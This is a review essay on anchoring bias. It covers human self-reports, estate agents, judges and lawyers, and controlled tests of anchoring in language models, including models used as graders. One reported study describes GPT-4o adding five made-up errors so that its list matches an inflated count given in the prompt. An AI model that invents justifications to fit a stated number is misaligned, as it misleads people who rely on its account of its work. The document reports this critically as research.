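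One person's behaviour is some evidence, though weak, about the average, so this anchor was informative and people could plausibly have used it, unlike a number on an adhesive note. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should tend to deny the influence of irrelevant anchors even when those anchors affect their answers, and to admit the influence of informative ones even when they don't. The Virginia experiments and the Michigan one fit this prediction, but they used different questions and students, and nobody varied the anchor's plausibility within a single experiment while holding its effect constant.

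Nisbett and Wilson also compared how many people reported an influence with how many had probably experienced one. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs meant to bring particular answers to mind later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt the answer "Tide", the detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

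For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson then divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whose answer the word pair had changed. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more people reported one than had probably been affected. So even if the share of people who say an anchor influenced them matched the share it affected, they might not be the same people.

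Nisbett and Wilson propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report counts as evidence of insight only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has read a description of the situation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read about a job applicant and made four judgments about her, including how intelligent she was. The experimenters varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, and asked the women how each had affected their judgments. Their reports about the intelligence judgment were very accurate (a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects), but the guesses of observers who never saw the application were just as accurate (0.98). For the other three judgments, neither group was usefully accurate.

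Wilson and colleagues had no outside observers in their anchoring experiments, so they can't say whether the students' reports contained anything an observer could not have guessed. An observer who knew only the anchor and the student's answer would be a useful comparison.

The 1977 article has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which influences would work were, by their account, no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more to their answer. Critics later reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found signs that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

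People can sometimes describe how they used a number. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people described adjusting from a starting value when they had thought of it themselves, but not when an experimenter had supplied it. Those who didn't mention adjustment were not necessarily denying that the number influenced them, and it may have done so without serving as a starting point.

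### A later experiment with a different result

Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, knew of only one earlier article, by Wilson and colleagues, that had directly examined whether people believed an anchor had influenced them. A result from their own experiment seems to contradict that article. They analysed answers from 385 people recruited online, who read about a man with chronic leg pain after a car crash. One group then spun a virtual wheel numbered 0 to 10 that always stopped on 8, and another spun one that always stopped on 2. Both groups said whether the man's typical pain was higher than, lower than or equal to that number, then rated the pain from 0 to 10. A third group spun a wheel of letters, and a fourth gave a rating without spinning a wheel.

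The wheel anchored people's ratings, with a median of 8 after the high number, 6 after the low number and 7 in each of the other two groups. Most people denied any influence, but 35% of the high-number group and about 20% of the low-number group admitted one. Ratings differed significantly between the groups only among people who admitted an influence, so Lewinson and Katz conclude that the wheel affected only those people.

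The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The p-value for the deniers was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so there may well have been a real difference. The test also compared all four groups at once, which made it less sensitive to a difference between the high-number and low-number groups. Lewinson and Katz also don't report testing whether the wheel affected people who admitted an influence more than people who denied one.

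Selection could also have hidden an effect among people who denied being influenced. Suppose the wheel shifted everyone's rating by a point, and people judged whether it had influenced them by how close their rating was to its number. People with high ratings in the high-number group would admit an influence and drop out of the comparison, as would people with low ratings in the low-number group. Those left in both groups would have middling ratings, so the wheel would seem to have had little effect on them. This problem is worse with two opposite anchors than in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, where every anchor was high.

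Still, the ratings are some evidence that the effect was concentrated in a minority. In the high-number group, 39% gave a rating of exactly 8, compared with 18% of those who spun the letter wheel. This difference of 21 or 22 percentage points is close to the difference in admissions, which was about 19 points (35% against 17%). Perhaps about a fifth of the group repeated the wheel's number and knew it, or perhaps they noticed the match only when Lewinson and Katz asked about it.

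The letter wheel provides a baseline that Wilson and colleagues did not have. It showed people a C or an I, which could hardly suggest a pain rating, yet 17% said it had influenced them. Lewinson and Katz suspect that some participants assumed the wheel must matter because they had been asked to spin it. Presumably, some people in the number groups also reported an influence for this reason.

The fourth group provides the most direct check on whether people who said the number influenced them were right, because its members rated the man's pain before seeing any number. They then reread the description, spun the wheel that stopped on 8 and rated him again. Afterwards, 19 of the 87 said the number had influenced them. These 19 gave higher ratings than the people who denied an influence, but their second ratings did not differ significantly from their first. They may have rated the pain high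 from the start and inferred an influence because their ratings matched the wheel. However, with only 19 people, the test could easily have missed a small change.

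## Professional judgments and the considerations professionals list

Unlike the students who guessed the number of physicians in a phone book, estate agents and judges have to defend their figures, and their professions have firm norms about which grounds are acceptable. A professional who leaves an anchor out of her reasons may be unaware of its effect, or she may know about it and think it isn't an acceptable reason to list.

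### Estate agents and the listing price

Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment used two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, officially appraised at $74,900 and $135,000. According to Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, dozens of estate agents each toured one of the houses. They had 20 minutes to look around and a ten-page packet describing the property, other houses for sale in the neighbourhood and recent sales nearby. The packets differed only in the listing price, which was 11 to 12% below the appraised value, 4% below, 4% above or 11 to 12% above.

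The agents then estimated the appraised value, a suitable price to advertise, a reasonable price for a buyer to pay and the lowest offer they would accept as the seller. The table shows their average answers for the more expensive house.

| Agents' estimate | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
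| Price to advertise | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable price to pay | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

The average appraisal was $14,550 higher with the highest listing price than with the lowest. Dividing this by the $30,000 difference between the two listing prices gives 0.49. This ratio is comparable to an anchoring index, although it uses averages instead of medians. The other three answers give ratios from 0.42 to 0.53.

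Most of the increase came between the two lowest listing prices. The remaining $20,000 in listing price added only about $2,000 to the average appraisal. Perhaps agents took a very low price as a sign of a hidden fault and mostly ignored a high one, but each average probably comes from too few agents to be sure. Results were similar for the cheaper house, and students who toured a house also valued it more highly when its listing price was higher.

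Northcraft and Neale also asked the agents for their top three considerations, and only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. The agents' rankings could still have been right. The house's size and condition presumably had a lot to do with why agents valued it at around $125,000 and not $60,000, but these features could not produce any difference between the groups because every agent saw the same house. The groups differed by $14,550, about 11% of the official appraisal. An agent could know that the listing price had moved her figure by that much and still truthfully rank it fourth. To check the ranking, researchers would have to vary the other features too, as Nisbett and Bellows did with the details about the job applicant.

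Asking agents directly whether the listing price influenced them would be more revealing. A column on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, describes a similar experiment in which 81% of agents said the listing price had no effect on their decision, compared with 63% of people outside the business. These figures need confirmation from the original research. According to the column, half the agents received a price far too high and half received one far too low, but Plous describes four prices.

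Agents may have had good reason to use the listing price, since it is an informative anchor. They did not simply accept it, as the average appraisals were all below it. Agents who saw a listing price of $149,900 valued the property about $21,000 lower on average. An agent who did this might well feel that she had rejected the listing price, even if she would have given a lower figure without seeing it. In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of sentencing experiments, Englich (2006) makes a similar point about defence lawyers. She argues that people are more likely to notice themselves resisting information than being drawn towards it.

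Later research on property valuation is mixed. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, showed some expert appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert. Their valuations differed from those of appraisers who did not see it in the direction anchoring predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. An expert's valuation should be at least as informative as a seller's asking price, so the size of the effect evidently depends on more than how informative the number is.

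### Lawyers and loaded dice

Sentencing experiments can use anchors that no professional could defend. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports four studies with legal professionals in Germany. In the first, the anchor came from an irrelevant source, a journalist who asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than a given number, either one year or three years.

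The second study used the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file and the relevant parts of the penal code, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

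Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the third study, junior lawyers with some courtroom experience threw dice to determine the demand and wrote the result on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was again three or nine months. Sentences ranged from one to twelve months on probation and were longer after the higher demand.

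*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. It includes the three sentencing studies and several experiments by the American researchers Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who also tested judges with numbers that should not have affected their decisions.

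| Researchers | Anchor | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Englich, Mussweiler and Strack | Journalist's question | 42 | 0.83 |
| Englich, Mussweiler and Strack | Demand described as random | 39 | 0.71 |
| Englich, Mussweiler and Strack | Demand from dice | 52 | 0.80 |
| Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich | Figure in a meritless objection | 116 | 0.42 |
| Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich | Award on a television court show | 82 | 0.69 |
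| Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich | Figure in inadmissible evidence | 100 and 75 | 0.58 and 0.86 |

The German studies compared a high anchor with a low one, while the American experiments compared an anchor with no anchor, which tends to give a smaller effect. Across all 29 studies, the average d was 0.91 for high versus low anchors and 0.58 for an anchor versus none. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of possible publication bias, so both averages may be too high.

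The dice study is too small to give a precise effect size, with a 95% confidence interval for d of roughly 0.2 to 1.4. The American experiments independently support the broader finding that improper numbers influence judges, though not the dice result in particular. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie report further experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Misleading numbers shifted the judges' decisions in hypothetical cases, and judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years.

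Results for legal professionals vary widely, however. Franck and colleagues' experiments, which included experienced international arbitrators, produced an effect size (d) of 1.75 in one comparison and 0.03 in another. In Englich's 2005 experiments, a courtroom heckler shouted either for five years in jail or for the defendant's release, and the effect sizes were 0.92 and 0.16.

Experience did not prevent anchoring among the German lawyers. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, gave sentences almost 8 months longer when the student demanded 34 months than when he demanded 12. The difference is about 0.36 of a month for each extra month demanded, the same ratio as in the wheel of fortune experiment. But the three experiments in the article that reported this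 result had only 19, 44 and 16 participants, and the confidence intervals for the last two include zero.

Records of real cases also show that judges' sentences follow prosecutors' demands, as Englich notes. This is weaker evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors ask for longer sentences when crimes are more serious.

### What the lawyers said about their decisions

After choosing a sentence in the dice study, the junior lawyers answered yes or no to whether the demand was relevant to their decision, and 79% said it was not. A lawyer could give that answer because a dice roll is not a proper legal ground for a sentence, which would be true even if the roll had influenced her sentence. The lawyers' answers, unlike those of the students in Virginia, may therefore not be denials of influence.

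Englich notices the same ambiguity in the answers of the other 21%. She thinks it unlikely that so many lawyers considered dice a legitimate basis for punishment, and suggests that some of those who said yes had realised the number had influenced them. A no could likewise be a denial of influence, but nothing in the question shows which meaning a lawyer had in mind.

Even if every "no" was a denial, the numbers only weakly support the conclusion that some denials were false. With a d of 0.80 and bell-shaped distributions, the dice must have affected at least 31% of the lawyers. Only 21% called the demand relevant, so at least 10% would have been affected and denied it. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the minimum share affected falls to about 6%, and all of them could have answered yes. Englich's review does not separately compare the two demands for the lawyers who answered no.

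Professionals' confidence is also a poor guide to how much an anchor influenced them. In a 2005 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, lawyers with experience of criminal cases felt much surer of their sentences than lawyers without it, but the two groups were about equally anchored. Participants' certainty was unrelated to how much the sentencing demand influenced them.

The same study comes closest to recording lawyers' reasons. Defence lawyers read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence. They recommended longer sentences after the higher demand (d = 1.25, n = 42). When asked what strategy they had followed, none said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor's demand. They mentioned countering the prosecution's case, seeking an acquittal, pushing for probation or asking for the lowest possible sentence.

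By the same overlap calculation, the demand affected at least 47% of these lawyers, or about 17% at the bottom of the confidence interval. None of them said they had followed it. Englich concludes that the influence was unintended, but the answers don't quite establish this. A lawyer who asks for "the lowest possible sentence" may mean the lowest that a judge would take seriously, and that could reasonably be higher when the prosecutor wants 34 months. Her description of her strategy would then be true, even though it didn't mention that the strategy took the prosecutor's demand into account.

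Englich and Rost tested whether the strength of the defence's arguments affected sentences. They gave participants a shoplifting case with the three defence arguments that experienced judges had rated either strongest or weakest. The prosecutor's demand affected sentences, but the strength of the arguments had no detectable effect. When asked, participants could still tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. A judge in this position could write a sensible justification that cited the best arguments in the file, even though weaker arguments would have led to much the same sentence.

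The dice may also influence which arguments come to mind. In the fourth study of *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, participants threw dice to set a sentencing demand, then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. They recognised incriminating words faster after a high demand than after a low one. If incriminating arguments also came to mind more easily when they chose a sentence, participants could have named arguments that affected their decision without mentioning that the dice had made them think of those arguments.

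### Whether professional norms explain the omissions

Plous suggests that some estate agents may have been reluctant to admit relying on the listing price, but he thinks many were probably unaware of its effect. The result fits either explanation. Agents are supposed to know what a house is worth, so it is awkward for them to give the listing price as a reason for their valuation. An agent might also take a question about her main considerations as a request for grounds she could defend to a client, rather than for an account of her thinking. Leaving out the listing price would then be neither dishonest nor a sign that she was unaware of its effect.

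The norm is stricter for judges. A judge who sees a figure in inadmissible evidence is supposed to disregard it. Citing the figure in a written judgment would mean admitting a legal error, so its absence is very weak evidence of whether the judge noticed its influence.

Deliberate concealment is more plausible with a listing price than with dice. An agent could knowingly use the listing price because it is useful evidence, and then not mention it. A lawyer who noticed that the dice were raising the sentence she chose would have no good reason to allow it, and would presumably correct for the effect, though perhaps not enough. However, some of the junior lawyers may have knowingly treated the dice number as if it were a real demand, because the questionnaire presented it as the prosecutor's demand and judges ordinarily take such demands into account.

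Norms could also mislead professionals about their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments by looking for plausible causes, and professional training provides a ready list. An agent who has learned that valuations depend on recent sales nearby may sincerely but wrongly infer that hers did too. Professional norms can't fully explain why people deny an anchor's influence, since the Virginia students in two experiments had no such norms to follow and most of them still denied it.

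An experiment could test whether agents are reluctant to name the listing price as a reason. After the agents had written down their valuations, researchers could tell half of them that their firm accepts the listing price as a ground for a valuation and tell the other half that it does not, then ask both groups for their reasons. Because the valuations would already be written, a difference in how often the two groups named the listing price would show how much the norm affects what agents report. If agents who were told the firm accepts it still rarely named it, reluctance would be a poor explanation for the omission.

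## Controlled tests of anchoring in language-model estimates

Researchers can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times, so they can measure quite precisely how far a number in the prompt moves its answers, but their results conflict. Some models nearly repeat a number that the prompt describes as random, others give much the same answer whatever the number is, and one model ignored the number on some questions and repeated it on others. Part of the conflict disappears when we separate questions a model can answer from questions it can't, and numbers that might be evidence from numbers that clearly aren't.

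### Hints, budgets and slot machines

Early tests mostly used anchors that a sensible reader would take into account. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and other models estimation questions with hints in the prompt, such as facts and expert opinions, and found that anchoring by these hints was common. But a model that disregarded experts would often give worse estimates. We can't tell from this study whether an irrelevant number would also have anchored the estimates.

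Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Their anchoring test has a similar ambiguity. The model plays a manager who must choose what share of a resource to spend on something, such as promoting a new telecoms package. In one version, the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A computer program picked that number, but a manager asked this at work would assume that somebody had proposed spending about that much. There is also no correct share to compare the answer with. Malberg and colleagues report evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the models.

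Besides its 60 two-step questions, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, SynAnchors, has 40 that each follow a sentence about a clearly irrelevant number, like the slot machine sentence in the pelican prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drafted the questions. Human reviewers kept questions with answers they could verify, and tested the models to make sure they didn't already know those answers.

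For each of the 40 questions, Huang and colleagues compared 100 answers given after the unrelated sentence with 100 given without it. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets differed significantly and the average relative change exceeded 20%. The table shows their results for 11 models.

| Model | Two-step: average index | Two-step: questions anchored | Unrelated number: average relative change | Unrelated number: questions anchored |
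|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.54 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 0.62 | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 0.30 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 0.23 | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 0.23 | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 0.33 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 0.27 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 0.16 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 0.11 | 12.8% |
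| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 0.08 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 0.11 | 15.0% |

Across both kinds of question, the share counted as anchored ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The two reasoning models did best overall, but they are much larger than most of the others, so this comparison doesn't show whether reasoning or size matters more. Four of the small models produced invalid results in at least a tenth of their two-step tests. Because Huang and colleagues wanted questions that would bring out anchoring, the shares don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

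The results for unrelated numbers need particular care because the measure ignores the direction of the change. Huang and colleagues paired each answer given after the slot machine with one given without it, and divided the absolute difference by the answer given without it. Suppose a model normally estimates a pelican's weight at 8 kg. An answer of 12 kg after the slot machine stops on 114 gives a relative change of 0.5, but so does an answer of 4 kg, which has moved away from 114. The significance test doesn't solve this problem, because it detects shifts in either direction.

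Random variation inflates the measure too. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of about a third of their average, two answers picked at random will typically differ by more than 20%, even if the slot machine has no effect. This is true even after discarding the highest and lowest 15% of answers, as Huang and colleagues did. The two sets of answers would still have to differ significantly, but a consistent shift of less than 10% would be enough. The last column therefore shows how often an unrelated sentence changed a model's answers, not how often it pulled them towards the number.

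### Confidence without accuracy

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which questions an unrelated number will affect. They took 50 questions from Röseler and colleagues' published collection of human anchoring data and put the slot-machine sentence from SynAnchors before each one. In one prompt, the machine stops on either 64 or 79, and the model must then estimate how old Gandhi was when he died.

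Owusu and Feldman tested six small models, three each from the Llama and Qwen families. In each family, one was a base model, which had only learned to predict text, one was tuned to follow instructions, and one was a "distilled" version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They fixed nine possible answers to each question (for Gandhi, nine ages from 64 to 79) and calculated the probability that the model gave to each, rather than collecting written answers.

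A model's confidence on a question was the highest of these nine probabilities when there was no anchor. Its error was the distance between its probability-weighted average answer and the correct answer. The anchor's effect was the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moved from some answers to others when the slot machine appeared.

Less probability moved on questions where the models were more confident, with the share that moved falling by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference (p = 0.48). A model sure of a wrong age held to it about as firmly as one sure of the right age. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions. The results also resemble the finding that people who feel they know more about a question are less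 anchored on it.

Owusu and Feldman found a negligible link between confidence and resistance to anchoring when they pooled the two base models, and a stronger link in the versions with further training. When considered separately, each base model also moved less where it was more confident, although the evidence for the Qwen model was weak. They suggest that the pooled link was negligible because the two models' confidence scales don't match.

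*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites this work as a sign that anchoring is a failure of robustness and not simply of factual knowledge. But part of the link may just be arithmetic. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the slot machine's number triples the odds of one of them. That answer rises to 75%. If the model had instead favoured one answer at 95%, tripling the odds of the other would raise it only from 5% to about 14%. The anchor triples the odds in both cases, but the confident model looks more resistant because its probabilities change less. This matters for claims about what happens inside the model, though not to someone who only wants a stable answer.

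Total variation distance, like the SynAnchors measure, ignores direction, so Owusu and Feldman checked direction separately. In the base models, at least 92% of shifts went towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86% went towards high anchors but only 50 to 64% towards low ones, and shifts in random directions would give about 50%. High anchors also moved more probability than low ones. At least in these small instruction-tuned models, much of the effect of an unrelated low number on the answers is random disturbance rather than anchoring.

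### When the anchor is the only number available

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, compared questions a model can answer with questions nobody can answer. The anchoring part tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, on general-knowledge quantities and invented commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the familiar quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones, where the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose puts the typical index for people at about 0.49.

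The anchor could have moved the answers to almost half of the items on familiar facts without changing the median of 0. There were also exceptions among the invented quantities: for about 3 to 4% of them, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

Bose also tested whether the model was just acting out the known result of a famous experiment. In half of the conditions, the prompt told the model which kind of experiment it was taking part in. In a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group when the prompt presented an ordinary task, but did so on 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring. The index stayed at 0 on familiar facts and rose slightly on invented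 quantities, from 0.95 to 1.01 when the prompt included no description of the model's personality.

Bose points out that an index near 1, which looks like extreme anchoring, may also be a rational use of the only information available. Suppose a prompt asks whether a tonne of some unheard-of mineral costs more or less than $400, and then asks for the price. A person who had to answer might well say something near $400, assuming that whoever wrote the question chose that number for a reason. She would be treating it as an informative anchor, and she would have no obvious better option.

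The case for calling this a bias is stronger if the model is told that the number came from a slot machine, because $400 is then no better supported than $4 or $40,000. Even then, the model has no better estimate for the number to displace. It would be a more serious mistake for the model to explain its $400 by supply and demand for the mineral, because that explanation would be false. Admitting that it had no idea would be more useful than giving any figure.

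Bose also suggests that gpt-oss-120b doesn't rely partly on an anchor, whereas people do when they have partial knowledge. The experiment can't establish this, since it had no questions about which the model had partial knowledge. Bose acknowledges that such questions would be needed to separate bias from sensible use of the anchor. The experiment also tested only one model, with a single scenario for each kind of quantity.

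### Newer models, and five estimates instead of one

Jhang asked the models 50 questions about real quantities, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 of his own. With each anchor from the random-number generator, the models were also asked whether the answer was higher or lower, so they had to compare the two. Even so, gpt-oss-120b gave answers only about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one (an index of 0.04 on Jhang's logarithmic scale). Qwen3-8B, which ran without its reasoning mode, gave answers more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one.

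Jhang's screening shows that the strongest models have become hard to test with factual questions. Like GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer too many of the questions, at both low and high reasoning settings. He therefore reports these models' anchoring results only descriptively. Most of his questions came from SynAnchors, whose reviewers had picked them because models couldn't answer them, so this kind of benchmark evidently goes out of date as models improve.

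Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed the screening, and Jhang found no reliable effect of random anchors on either in formal tests. As he notes, this doesn't prove that there is no effect. But Sonnet's result is better evidence of resistance to anchoring than GPT-6.1 Sol's, because it is less likely to be explained by recall of the answers.

The study's main purpose was to find out whether models judge better when they give several estimates at once. In the five-estimate format, the model gives each estimate a weight for how likely it is, and the weights add up to 1. In one of Jhang's examples, the model has to estimate the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10,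 which gives a weighted average of 1.925%.

With random anchors, this format had opposite effects on two models.

| Model | Index with one estimate | Index with five estimates | High-anchor answers exceed low-anchor answers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | 115% with one estimate, 32% with five |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | 3% with one estimate, 17% with five |

Qwen3-8B may have been inclined to repeat the anchor, so that having to name four more numbers reduced its influence. The other model may have been inclined to give its own answer, and the anchor became an obvious candidate when it needed alternatives. Jhang didn't test this explanation and reports the changes as descriptive. They are still a reason not to call a response format a remedy after testing it on only one model.

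### How much depends on the set-up

The 2,430 versions of one experiment that Vaccaro compared also differed in how they presented the number to the model. Some prompts asked for a comparison with the anchor, some embedded it in the text and others mentioned it only incidentally. Some gave the model a human-like persona or an incentive, and others had no standing instruction. She points out that a researcher could report consistent anchoring in three models from different companies. This would look like a robustness check, even if the researcher had picked those models from a much larger set of results, most of which support a different conclusion.

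We should expect some of this spread, because people also show large effects when they consider a number as a possible answer and almost none when they merely come across it. A model's index should likewise vary with how the prompt presents the anchor. The formula probably contributes too, because it divides by the distance between the anchors. A chance difference of 5 between the medians gives an index of 0.5 if the anchors are 10 units apart, but only 0.05 if they are 100 apart. Vaccaro's versions with close anchors are therefore likely to be noisier, and some of the most extreme values may come from them.

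Bose describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro, who measured eleven biases in eight models with several wordings of each prompt. For most of the biases, this study also found that differences in wording added more uncertainty than random variation between answers did. Anchoring on factual quantities was weak, which fits Bose's own result for familiar facts.

AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible from irrelevant anchors and compares several ways a prompt can present them, according to Jhang. This should make it easier to tell whether two studies have conflicting findings about models or just used different kinds of anchor.

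To show that a particular rationale is incomplete, the researcher has to measure the shift in the estimate for the same model, question and wording, and check that it goes towards the irrelevant number. As with people, an average from other experiments can't show this.

### Earlier scores and stated error counts

Companies increasingly use language models to grade text, including the output of other models, and the grader's prompt may contain a score from an earlier round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such scores affect the new grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also included the attempt number and a "prior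 score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99.

The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Grader | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share of passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
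| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score, although two of the seven barely lowered theirs. The effect was weakest for code reviews. It had no simple relation to model size, since the smallest Llama model shifted far more than the two larger ones.

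It is less clear whether this is anchoring by an irrelevant number. The earlier scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine. A human grader who learned that a previous version had failed might also read the new one more critically. Kapetanovic and colleagues also note that the third condition added an attempt number and changed the layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so they couldn't check whether a high score would raise the grade.

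In two smaller experiments with GPT-4.1, the researchers varied the earlier score and kept the rest of the prompt the same. For a piece of creative writing, the average grade was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The grade was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, so GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the presence of a failing score and not to its size. For a summary of a text on relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27 points. That is closer to ordinary anchoring and roughly comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27. Each experiment used only one text, so we can't say which pattern is typical.

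Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a system that sorts messaging campaigns into three categories. They selected 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. This effect is at most related to anchoring, because a label isn't a number. Deferring to an earlier decision can also be reasonable, though the earlier classifier had been right only about half the time.

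The effect of a stated number can be much larger when the prompt asserts it as fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts said the passage had two more errors than it really did, and others said it had two fewer. This difference of four shifted the number of errors reported by 3.28 to 3.74 for two GPT and two Claude models, equivalent to an index of 0.82 to 0.94. The shift was only 0.21 and 0.14 for the two Gemini models, but they reported too few errors in every condition, so they weren't necessarily better at judging the passages independently.

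Yang doesn't claim that this is the same process as anchoring. The prompt told the models how many errors to find, so models that reported that number may just have been following instructions. The result is still a problem for anyone who grades proofreading by the number of errors found. In a follow-up with 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised the models' scores for matching the count by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their scores for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04.

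One of Yang's examples shows how a stated number can also affect the justification for an answer. GPT-4o read a passage with four errors and, when the prompt gave no number, found only one of them, "theirselves" for "themselves". When the prompt claimed that there were six errors, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four for spaces before punctuation marks, though the text had no such spaces. Someone who read only the list of errors would think the count of six was based on it, but the count very probably came from the prompt.

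## Anchors in price negotiations between people and between models

An opening offer reveals something about the person making it, who gains if the other side moves towards it. A buyer who raises her bid after hearing a high asking price may be anchoring on the number, or she may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that the seller has other bidders. The final price could be the same in both cases, so an effect of first offers on prices does not by itself show bias.

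### First offers between people

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, reported three experiments in which the side that made the first offer got the better price, whether it was buying or selling. In one, people negotiating the sale of a factory settled on $19.7 million when the buyer made the first offer and $24.8 million when the seller did.

This advantage disappeared when recipients of the offer thought about something that suggested a better price for themselves. Depending on the experiment, they thought about the opponent's alternatives to a deal, the worst price the opponent would accept, or their own target. This result fits anchoring, but thinking about the opponent's alternatives could also correct a mistaken guess about the strength of the opponent's position.

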